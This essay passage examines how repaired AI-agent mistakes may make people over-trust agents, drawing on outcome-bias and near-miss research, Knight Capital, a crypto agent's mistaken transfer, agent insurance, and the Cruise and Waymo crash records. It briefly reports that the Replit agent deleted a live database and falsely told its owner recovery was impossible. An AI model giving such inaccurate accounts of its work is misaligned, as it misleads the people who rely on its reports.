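Seeing the effects early matters even in software. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents that used models from 2025. By step 7, half of the runs contained the decisive mistake. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any visible sign of trouble. A list of changes after every command could make some of those signs visible earlier. But when an action is irreversible, even an immediate sign comes too late to prevent the loss.

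Noticing a mistake can still limit the harm. An agent that realizes it has paid the wrong supplier can stop before the next payment, tell someone, and ask for the money back. This would make later losses fewer and smaller, but it would not restore the first one.

Agents' skill at catching mistakes would be more valuable before an action takes effect. Because YoloFS holds changes back until the user accepts them, the agents in that test were in effect reviewing a draft. Other domains could offer similar previews. A payment system could hold a transfer for an hour and show the agent the recipient and the new balance, and a robot's controller could simulate a movement before carrying it out. Whether agents would catch as many mistakes in those domains is untested. A transfer to the wrong supplier could look correct in a preview, just as the damage in the other 3 YoloFS tasks looked to the agents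 like part of the job.

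## How people judge risk after a harmless outcome

The claim that repaired mistakes make people trust AI agents too much depends on people judging agents by the damage left after the repair. Psychologists have studied this kind of error for decades, mostly in judgements about doctors, gambles and hurricanes.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that tested for it. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across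 all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 points. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but those seven had shown the bias too.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. When the patient made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought outcomes should count. Among the 44 who thought they shouldn't, ratings were still higher after a success.

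Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario and had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome. Their results therefore can't show whether success made people too generous or failure made them too harsh. This matters for AI agents because, if people err only by being too harsh after bad luck, they may judge an agent quite accurately when its mistakes turn out well.

Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment measured delegation directly and included a baseline. They asked 111 students in a course on decision making to imagine that a classmate was choosing gambles for them both. The students first said how much they would pay, or would need to receive, to let the classmate make two more choices. They answered again after learning how the classmate's first two gambles had turned out.

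| Result of both gambles | More willing to delegate | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 18 | 1 | 37 |
| Lost | 5 | 20 | 30 |

Outcomes both raised and lowered students' willingness, although 60% of the students did not change their answers. The gambles were draws from decks of cards, so the results were weak evidence of the classmate's judgement. In half of the cases, the classmate who lost had made the better decision, which was to abandon an unfamiliar deck after a loss rather than after a win.

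Learning from outcomes is often reasonable because, as Baron and Hershey point out, an outcome can reveal something the decision-maker knew and the judge did not. People who watch an AI agent rarely know how often it makes mistakes, so they learn something about it when it deletes data. They learn much less about it from the recovery, because somebody else usually set up the backups before the agent acted. An operator who thinks better of the agent because the data came back makes much the same error as the students.

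Baron and Hershey describe an older study that is closer to this situation. Nurses judged a colleague who had made a mistake, such as leaving a bed rail down, and their view of her responsibility depended on whether the patient fell out of bed. Baron and Hershey caution that the nurses may have been making a fair inference, since a fall could suggest that the patient had been confused and obviously needed the rail.

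In research cited by Aiyer and colleagues, people showed less outcome bias after considering the decision-maker's intentions. An operator judging an agent could instead review its commands and permissions before finding out whether anyone had recovered the data.

### Near misses and later risks

Outcome bias concerns how people judge a past decision, while research on near misses also examines what they do next. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organizations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures because they count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one study, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success.

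In another experiment, students directed a simulated vehicle day by day, using estimates of possible wheel damage, and their choices affected their payoffs. Students who also read about earlier near misses took more risk than those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they can calculate. They argue that near misses made the danger feel smaller without giving people a sound reason to calculate a lower risk.

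How people judge risk after a near miss depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

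In a later hurricane experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, people told about a harmless near miss took less protective action than people given no information, which suggests that a harmless outcome can itself make people less careful. A near miss that made the possible harm obvious did not reduce protective action. Expertise may do little to prevent the effect of harmless near misses, since Newswise reported that the same researchers found it in professional risk experts as well as the general public.

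Robin Dillon-Merrill, who led much of this research, thinks that near misses change how people imagine the consequences of an event more than how likely they think it is. In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* (2020), she calls a near miss "resilient" if it makes a system seem robust and "vulnerable" if it makes the system seem fragile. If she is right, a programmer may know that an agent often deletes files and still stop worrying about it. That would be reasonable for files with good backups, but dangerous if the programmer felt the same about payments.

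Real behaviour doesn't always follow this pattern. Dillon-Merrill describes a 1998 study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many residents evacuated before the first, which struck North Carolina instead. The study found that this false alarm played only a minor role in residents' decisions about whether to heed the second warning. However, the residents had taken precautions the first time, so their experience differs from that of an operator who took none and escaped harm.

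Tinsley and colleagues use the term "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance. Restoring a database from a well-tested backup depends little on chance, so it hardly meets this definition, and feeling safer afterward can be justified.

Suppose an operator thinks a system's recovery rate for deletions is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. After the system recovers from one deletion, the operator should raise the probability of the 90% rate from 50% to about 64% (0.9 divided by 1.4). But the deletion also suggests that the agent deletes things it shouldn't, which may be relevant to how it would handle payments. Since the working backup has no bearing on payments, the operator can have good reason to trust the backups more while trusting the agent less with payments.

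### What people learn from experience

Most users form their opinion of an agent over many sessions, few of which involve serious damage. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared choices based on stated odds with choices based on experience. One of their examples of a choice based on experience is whether to back up a hard drive. People who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, while people who learn from experience tend to give them too little.

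In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 points. The average loss was the same for both options. People tended to prefer the certain loss at first, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they preferred the gamble. Checking every command is like the certain loss, because each check takes a little time and the command usually would have done no harm anyway.

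People who learn the odds from experience underweight rare losses partly because many of them never see one. If a loss has a 1 in 20 chance on each trial, about 60% of people who try ten times will not see it. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) describe other researchers' proposal that such small samples explain the whole difference between learning the odds by experience and reading them. They argue that people underweight rare events more than this sampling error explains.

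For agents, sampling error alone could be substantial. Tang and colleagues studied logs of 20,574 sessions and found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse. If that rate applied equally to every session, about two-thirds of developers would complete 750 sessions without seeing such an episode. They could be observant and rational and still have no personal experience of the worst outcomes.

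The two explanations call for different remedies. If small samples are the main problem, a company could combine its teams' records and show everyone how often serious damage occurs. This would help less if people discount rare losses even after seeing how often they occur. The company might then do better to set limits on payments in advance than to let experienced users decide when to relax them.

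### One deletion described in two ways

A company could accurately describe the Replit deletion in either of two short reports. It could write that an agent deleted a live database and that the platform's rollback restored it. Or it could add that the agent told the owner recovery was impossible, and that he got the data back only because he tried the rollback anyway.

Outcome bias would make readers judge the agent less harshly in both cases, because the data was recovered. Based on the near-miss experiments, readers of the second report should be more likely to restrict the agent, because it describes a disaster that almost happened, while the first describes one that was avoided. Someone who uses the agent daily might soon be influenced less by either report than by weeks of harmless sessions.

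The second report is more useful for judging the agent because it includes the false statement about recovery. But saying that something "almost happened" can exaggerate the danger. If nearly every user would have tried the rollback, the first report gives a better idea of the risk. Companies that want to correct for complacency should therefore report how the recovery happened and what would have prevented it, rather than just choosing the more alarming description.

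### Whether safety devices invite riskier behaviour

People may also take more risks because they know they are protected, regardless of what has happened to them before. Researchers call this risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. In his analysis, more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents offset the fall in deaths among people in cars.

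Later evidence casts doubt on an effect that strong. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. It found no significant evidence that belt use encouraged careless driving.

Rollback would do no good overall only if users became much more careless. If rollback repairs 95% of destructive actions that would otherwise all cause lasting losses, agents would have to take 20 times as many destructive actions to cancel the benefit. If it repairs 60%, 2.5 times as many would be enough.

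This calculation applies only to actions that can be rolled back. Suppose a user relies on checkpoints and lets an agent edit files and send email without approval. The checkpoints protect the files, but they can't undo any extra wrong emails. A user can also sensibly give an agent more freedom in a protected folder, then forget to withdraw it when the agent gets access to a bank account. Risk compensation, complacency and better supervision could all contribute to the rise in auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users.

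### Studies of people who use agents

Recent studies of AI users are relevant to these ideas but don't test them directly. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students trusted it least when it sent an email to a professor, where their trust averaged 3.10 out of 5 and their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes, but the students could verify the result, and their trust did not drop in the same way.

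These results count against the idea that trust earned on reversible tasks automatically spreads to irreversible ones. Students also judged the agent by more than the outcome, expressing regret when OpenClaw acted without showing them first, even when they rated the result a success. However, the students were new to such agents and spent only about 45 minutes in each session, and complacency might take months to develop. Because only one task sent something to an outsider, the study also can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the embarrassment of a bad email to a professor.

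In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about specific ways agents can fail. Participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it could happen. Users often forgot many kinds of failure when asked to recall them without prompting, so judgements based on memory may miss even some failures that users have seen. Fewer participants had encountered the exposure of sensitive information than any other failure, and it is among the hardest to undo. It may be rare, or users may not find out about it.

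*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment with the roles reversed, in which an AI assistant corrects a human adviser's error. The researchers expected the correction to reduce the loss of trust, because it might signal that the process has safeguards. The same reasoning could apply to a user who sees rollback repair an agent's mistake. The user may be right to trust the agent with rollback, but would be wrong to extend that trust to the same agent without it.

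None of these three studies measures trust or delegation after someone has undone an AI agent's error, so applying the older experiments to that case is an inference. Researchers could test this inference by showing all participants an agent making the same mistake. Some would see the damage repaired, some would see it remain, and some would not learn the outcome. Researchers could ask each participant how large a payment they would let the agent make on its own. If repaired damage misleads people, those who saw the repair should allow larger payments than those who never learned the outcome.

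### Whether news coverage has the opposite effect

Many people learn about agents' mistakes from the news, and dramatic coverage may make them overestimate the danger. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimated how often dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, kill people and underestimated quieter ones, such as diabetes. A story about an agent that wipes a company's data in nine seconds is easy to remember, and readers who missed the later news of a recovery may still believe the loss was permanent.

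News coverage and everyday use could therefore distort judgements in opposite directions. An executive who has never used an agent may read about one deleting data and refuse to let an agent do a harmless job, while a programmer who has had hundreds of uneventful sessions may give the same agent too much access. The two errors would cancel out only by coincidence, and a company's risk would depend on which person sets the permissions.

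News coverage may also draw attention to the wrong mistakes. A deleted database makes a better story than a series of small payments to the wrong supplier, although the database may be easier to recover than the money. Readers could overestimate how often agents destroy data and underestimate how often they would lose money without anyone noticing.

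## Errors in finance and in physical machines

The earlier examples used a hypothetical figure, that people can undo only 20% of agents' payment mistakes. The real share may be higher, since banks and exchanges have long had ways to reverse or repay some errors. Nobody can reverse an injury caused by a physical machine, but one kind, the driverless car, has now covered enough miles to show how often it injures people.

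### When a payment becomes final

Settlement is the step at which money or shares change owners. Once settlement is final, the sender cannot revoke the transfer and must correct a mistake either by persuading the recipient to pay the money back or by going to court. Large transfers between banks often become final almost at once. Cryptocurrency transfers usually become final within minutes, and usually no bank is involved that could return the money.

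Card payments are easier to recover. A cardholder typically has a few months to dispute a payment, and the cardholder's bank can take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. Even if the customer recovers the full amount, the merchant may already have shipped the goods and can be left with a lasting loss.

Chargebacks mostly deal with fraud, undelivered goods and similar complaints. It is less clear what happens when a customer lets an agent spend money and the agent buys the wrong thing. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems for recording what a user has authorized an agent to buy, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. In a dispute, such a record could help either the customer or the merchant by showing whether the agent exceeded its permission.

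The recovery share for payments therefore depends on how the agent pays, so finance is too broad a category to have one recovery share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent makes 60% of its wrong payments by card, 30% by bank transfer and 10% in cryptocurrency, and that the recovery shares are 0.80, 0.30 and 0.05. The overall share is then 0.575, and 100 wrong payments leave about 43 lasting losses instead of 80. If the recovery share in software is 0.95, wrong payments leave 8.5 times as many lasting losses as the same number of software errors. If it is 0.60, the two are nearly equal.

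### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing program, which used no AI, began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Knight accepted the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), without admitting or denying its findings.

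To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote code to replace an old function, Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

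In the last days of July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no second person check the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without regard to how many shares it had already bought or sold. The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

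Meanwhile, Knight's staff tried a kind of rollback by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Returning to the earlier software made things worse, because those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there as well.

Even a correct rollback would have stopped only further trades. Each completed trade was a contract with someone who had accepted the price and might have traded again since. American shares took three working days to settle in 2012, so most of the money and shares had not yet changed hands when Knight stopped the program, but the trades were already binding. Knight met only the first of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for an exact restore. It had a record of the trades, but it could not cancel them on its own, and outsiders had already relied on them.

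Knight could still compensate for the trades by selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, and the second set of trades recovered all but about 7% of that. The loss left Knight with what the SEC calls "significant net capital problems", and the firm's parent merged with a competitor the following year.

The speed of the error left people little time to intervene. If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million per second. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where they accumulated, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. At that rate, the positions would have passed the limit in under a second and reached $200 million in less than a minute and a half. If trading had stopped automatically at $200 million, the same percentage loss would have been about $14 million.

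Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm complied. The SEC disagreed, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Finance has stricter safeguards than most software work, which should lower k, but Knight's case is a reason to check that required safeguards exist before relying on them.

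Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million, about one-sixtieth of the 2012 loss. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

### Which trades an exchange will cancel

Exchanges can cancel trades, as they did after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all at prices more than 60% above or below the shares' prices shortly before.

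The exchanges used rules that let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning trades at obviously wrong prices. These rules don't help a trader who made unintended trades at believable prices, as Knight mostly did. The SEC counted 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, but few of the moves were large enough for cancellation. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

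An AI agent that bought the wrong company's shares at the market price would have no better claim to have the trade cancelled than Knight did. If it paid 100 times the market price, the exchange might cancel the trade. The largest and most visible pricing errors can therefore be easier to reverse than ordinary errors.

Cancelling trades also doesn't return everyone to their original position. Suppose an investor bought shares for $1 during the crash and resold them for $20 a few minutes later, when they were worth $30. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the investor must buy shares at $30 to deliver the ones sold for $20. A seller who accepted a price 59% below the earlier price gets nothing back.

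### An agent that gave away its tokens

Language-model agents have lost money too. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet of the cryptocurrency SOL. According to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026), the agent's goal was to turn $50,000 of SOL into $1 million. Soon after, a user of the social network X asked the agent for 4 SOL. The agent instead sent him about 52.4 million units of LOBSTAR, a joke cryptocurrency associated with the agent. This was about 5% of all LOBSTAR.

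The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, so its size is well established, but estimates of its value differ. Whale Alert puts it at about $442,000, while Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, gives roughly $250,000. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. Selling 5% of a small cryptocurrency at once would push its price down, so the owner probably could not have sold the tokens for anything near $442,000. The price later rose by about 32%, and the story may have served as publicity.

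The cause is uncertain too. Whale Alert cites observers who suspect a misplaced decimal point or a fault in the interface, and Sikder reports that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) instead blames a crash that erased what the agent knew about its balance but left its wallet intact, after which the agent mistook its entire holding for a recent purchase. In a post that ForkLog reproduces, the agent wrote that it "just tried to send a beggar four dollars". This account, like the Replit and PocketOS agents' explanations, is weak evidence of the cause, and it doesn't match the request for 4 SOL, which was worth far more than $4.

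Either fault could easily occur in ordinary software work, where a programmer might restart the session, correct the number and continue. In this case, restarting could not recover the tokens, because only the recipient could return them. A limit on the size of each transfer would have prevented most of the loss, whichever explanation is right.

One famous transfer shows that such a loss can happen, but not how often. Anthropic's logs include a group of agents trading cryptocurrency but don't record their profits or losses. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, one recent model never made a similar unit error, so newer agents may be less prone to such errors.

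### Insuring users against an agent's mistakes

Even when nobody can reverse a payment, somebody can agree in advance to repay the loss. The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues proposed in April 2026, sets rules for who holds the money while an agent works and who pays if the agent fails. It doesn't make the agent more reliable. Some of the researchers work for companies that build systems for agents' transactions, so they have an interest in the standard's adoption.

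The standard treats tasks differently depending on what the user could lose. If an agent writes a report, the user risks only the fee, which a third party holds in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the work is done. If the agent trades currency, it needs the user's money before anyone can check the result, so holding back the fee gives little protection. An underwriter can then insure the money for a premium, and may also ask the agent's provider to deposit collateral, which the provider forfeits if the agent fails in a way the policy covers.

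In the paper's example, a user named Andy wants to convert $10 into Canadian dollars. His $2 fee goes into escrow, he pays a 20-cent premium, and the provider deposits $1. If the conversion succeeds, the provider receives the fee and gets its deposit back. If it fails in a way the policy covers, Andy files a claim and the underwriter repays his loss up to the policy's limit. Andy can decline the insurance, but then he must explicitly accept the whole risk before his money moves.

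Hua and colleagues also simulate a market of this kind, in which the underwriter sets the premium by a formula equivalent to

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Here p is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of a covered failure, M is the money at risk, D is the collateral, and λ is a margin for costs and profit. If $1,000 is at risk, the collateral is $500, the chance of failure is 15% and the margin is 20%, the premium is 0.15 × $500 × 1.2, or $90.

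The simulation covers 5,000 transactions, with an average failure probability of 15%.

| Margin (λ) | Users who bought cover | Fall in users' average loss | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.6% | 61% | Insolvent |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 24% | Solvent |

Hua and colleagues chose the numbers to test the mechanism and don't claim they match real markets. Their measure of users' losses leaves out premiums, so a user who pays $90 for cover and then gets $1,000 back counts as having lost nothing. The table therefore makes users look better off than they were.

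The arrangement depends on a good estimate of p. When the simulated underwriter recognized none of the risk, cover became so cheap that 82% of users bought it, and the underwriter's deficit grew from 1,412 to 67,483. A real underwriter could similarly underestimate the risk by judging payment agents on their lasting losses in software. If it estimated the chance of failure at one-sixteenth of the true value in the example with $500 of collateral, the premium before any margin would fall from $75 to less than $5, while the average cost of claims would stay at $75.

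Insurers may already be taking on this risk without pricing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional errors, whose premiums don't account for agents. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys measured different things, since management can be adequate without being mature, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some underwriters are too optimistic.

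Insurance lets the insured user recover a larger share of a loss by shifting it to the underwriter or provider. It works best for financial losses. Hua and colleagues leave open how to compensate people for harms without an agreed price, such as a loss of privacy or psychological harm. They also note that someone must decide whether the agent failed, which is easier for a currency exchange than for bad advice.

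### The Cruise injury of October 2023

Physical machines can cause harm that money can only partly remedy. Driverless cars, though not language-model agents, act in public places without a human operator, and their crashes are unusually well documented.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the Cruise car ran over the woman and stopped. It then wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

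Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road. Here the car had misdiagnosed the collision, so pulling over added to the harm, as removing the new code did when Knight's staff misdiagnosed their problem.

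In November Cruise filed a recall of 950 vehicles with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and corrected the fault with a wireless update (NHTSA, 2023). Cruise told NHTSA that it had corrected another fault in March of that year with a single software release for all its vehicles.

Cruise's update could not undo the woman's injuries, but it could protect other pedestrians. Cruise could correct the fault quickly because all its cars used the same software, whereas human drivers learn very little from another person's crash. But the shared software also meant that every car had the fault until Cruise corrected it.

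Such a fault can stay hidden for a long time. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports Cruise's estimate that, without the update, its cars might have had a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once every 100 million miles.

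A duty to report makes it much harder to conceal an accident, but regulators may still have to find out for themselves what happened. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, and its investigation of Cruise followed two such reports about pedestrians, according to NHTSA. However, in early communications after this crash, Cruise told some regulators that its car had stopped and didn't mention the dragging, Fortune reports. Cruise acknowledged that this was part of the reason California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Koopman (2024) recounts that the company then dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24%.

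### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has driven much further without a human driver than Cruise did. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers for 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found that, per mile, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police than human drivers did.

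Later figures are similar or better.

| Miles, and end of period | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million, September 2025 | 82% fewer | 90% fewer |
| 220 million, March 2026 | 82% fewer | 94% fewer |

The 127-million-mile figures come from *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who are Waymo's own researchers. The 220-million-mile figures come from a company statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Serious crashes are rare, so estimates for them are less precise. Scanlon and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100% for the reduction in serious or fatal crashes.

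Waymo has an interest in these results, but it doesn't control all the evidence. Its crash reports go to NHTSA, where outsiders can examine them. Insurance claims provide another check, because people outside the company decide whether to file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were almost as large compared with recent cars with driver-assistance technology.

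Scanlon and colleagues also estimate that people driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human crash rate. One reason is that human drivers crash far more often per mile late at night, when Waymo does a relatively large share of its driving. A comparison that ignored this difference would make Waymo's cars look less safe than they are. Comparing agents in software and finance would require similar adjustments for task difficulty.

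The mileage does not rule out rare faults. A fault that causes a serious collision once every 100 million miles on average has about an 11% chance of causing none in 220 million miles. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not apply to other roads.

These reductions don't give a value for k, because they compare machines with people rather than one domain of agent work with another. But they count against the assumption that agents must cause more lasting harm wherever harm is hard to undo, since a low enough accident rate can make up for a very low recovery share. Injuries caused by Waymo's cars are no easier to undo than those caused by Cruise's were, yet Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers.

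Waymo achieved that rate with a purpose-built system, years of testing and a limited set of roads. A general language model connected to a robot arm has none of these advantages. In a test described earlier, a model damaged its robot's hardware. Anthropic's logs don't show whether the agents that moved laboratory chemicals caused any harm.

### How the domains compare

| | Software | Finance | Driverless cars |
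|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Often possible if a copy exists, impossible for leaks | Common for disputed card payments, rare after final settlement | Possible for vehicles, limited for injuries |
| Speed | PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds | Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes | A collision takes moments |
| Severity | Mostly lost work and interrupted service | From a few dollars to the survival of a firm | Up to death |
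| Safeguards before action | Mostly permissions and approvals that users choose | Legally required limits for brokers, few for private cryptocurrency wallets | Permits, testing and restricted areas |
| Reporting duties | Few, mainly for leaked personal data | Extensive for regulated firms, few for individuals | US companies must report crashes |

The differences within finance are about as large as those between finance and software. A mistaken card payment is like a deleted file that has a backup, because there is an established way to reverse it and the user has time to do so. A mistaken cryptocurrency transfer is closer to a leaked document, because it usually can't be undone. Speed distinguishes the domains less than one might expect, since errors in software, finance and physical machines can all happen too fast for a person watching to stop them. A fast error matters less in software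 only when the agent can't access the backup.

Driverless cars differ most clearly in the severity of their errors. They are also subject to the strictest reporting rules in the table, so researchers can estimate injuries per mile. Researchers cannot yet estimate lasting losses per million agent actions in software or finance with similar confidence.

### Moving agents from software to payments or machines

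An agent's record in software is better evidence about some types of failure in a new domain than about others. Knight's loss began with an incomplete installation and a neglected piece of old code. Lobstar Wilde apparently either mishandled a number or lost track of its balance. A record in software could show a tendency to make mistakes like these, even if backups had repaired all the damage. The Cruise car, however, failed to detect a person underneath it, and no amount of coding would test an agent's ability to do that.

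A company that lets a coding agent make payments can raise the recovery share without improving the agent. It can start with card payments, which it has a right to dispute, and add bank transfers and cryptocurrency later. It can also hold each payment for a day, as Railway now delays deletions for 48 hours. The delay helps only if a person or an automated system checks the payments in the meantime.

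The company also needs a limit on total spending. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single trade would have stopped few of them, if any. Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens in one transfer, which a limit on single transfers would have blocked. An agent that can pay quickly and repeatedly needs both limits, and they have to take effect automatically.

Operators of physical machines have fewer ways to improve recovery from accidents, so they must mostly make accidents rarer and less harmful. A laboratory can limit a robot's speed and force, keep people out of its reach, and have it handle water before sodium. The robot's early mistakes would then damage only equipment, and the laboratory could correct the software before anyone was exposed to the robot. The robot's record with water would still provide little evidence about accidents that only sodium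 can cause, such as a fire when the metal gets wet.

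## Whether small accidents predict large ones in other industries

Safety engineers in older industries see many minor accidents and very few disasters, and they have argued for most of a century over whether the minor ones give warning of the disasters. Predicting a robot's record with sodium from its record with water raises a similar question. If minor accidents do give warning, they are a leading indicator, meaning a measure that changes before an outcome and helps to predict it. Records from mines, refineries and nuclear plants can show when a count of small events has been a useful warning and when it has misled people, though they can't show how AI agents behave.

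### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety professionals draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) calls the triangle's assumptions a cornerstone of workplace safety, and regulators use them to justify requiring companies to report injuries.

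Heinrich's evidence is hard to assess. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives the counts behind his ratio as 1,666 major or fatal injuries, 48,334 minor injuries and 500,000 accidents without injury. Somebody may have calculated these counts from the ratio, since dividing 50,000 injuries in the ratio 1 to 29 gives 1,667 and 48,333, and 500,000 is exactly ten times 50,000. The foundry study still applies the ratio to a single explosion in China, and infers that there were also 29 accidents with minor injuries and 300 with none. It does not report that anyone observed those 329 accidents.

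Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original data are not available. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) add in *Heinrich Revisited* that it is unclear whether the data came from one workplace or a whole industry. It is also hard to see how anyone in the 1920s could have recorded half a million accidents that hurt nobody.

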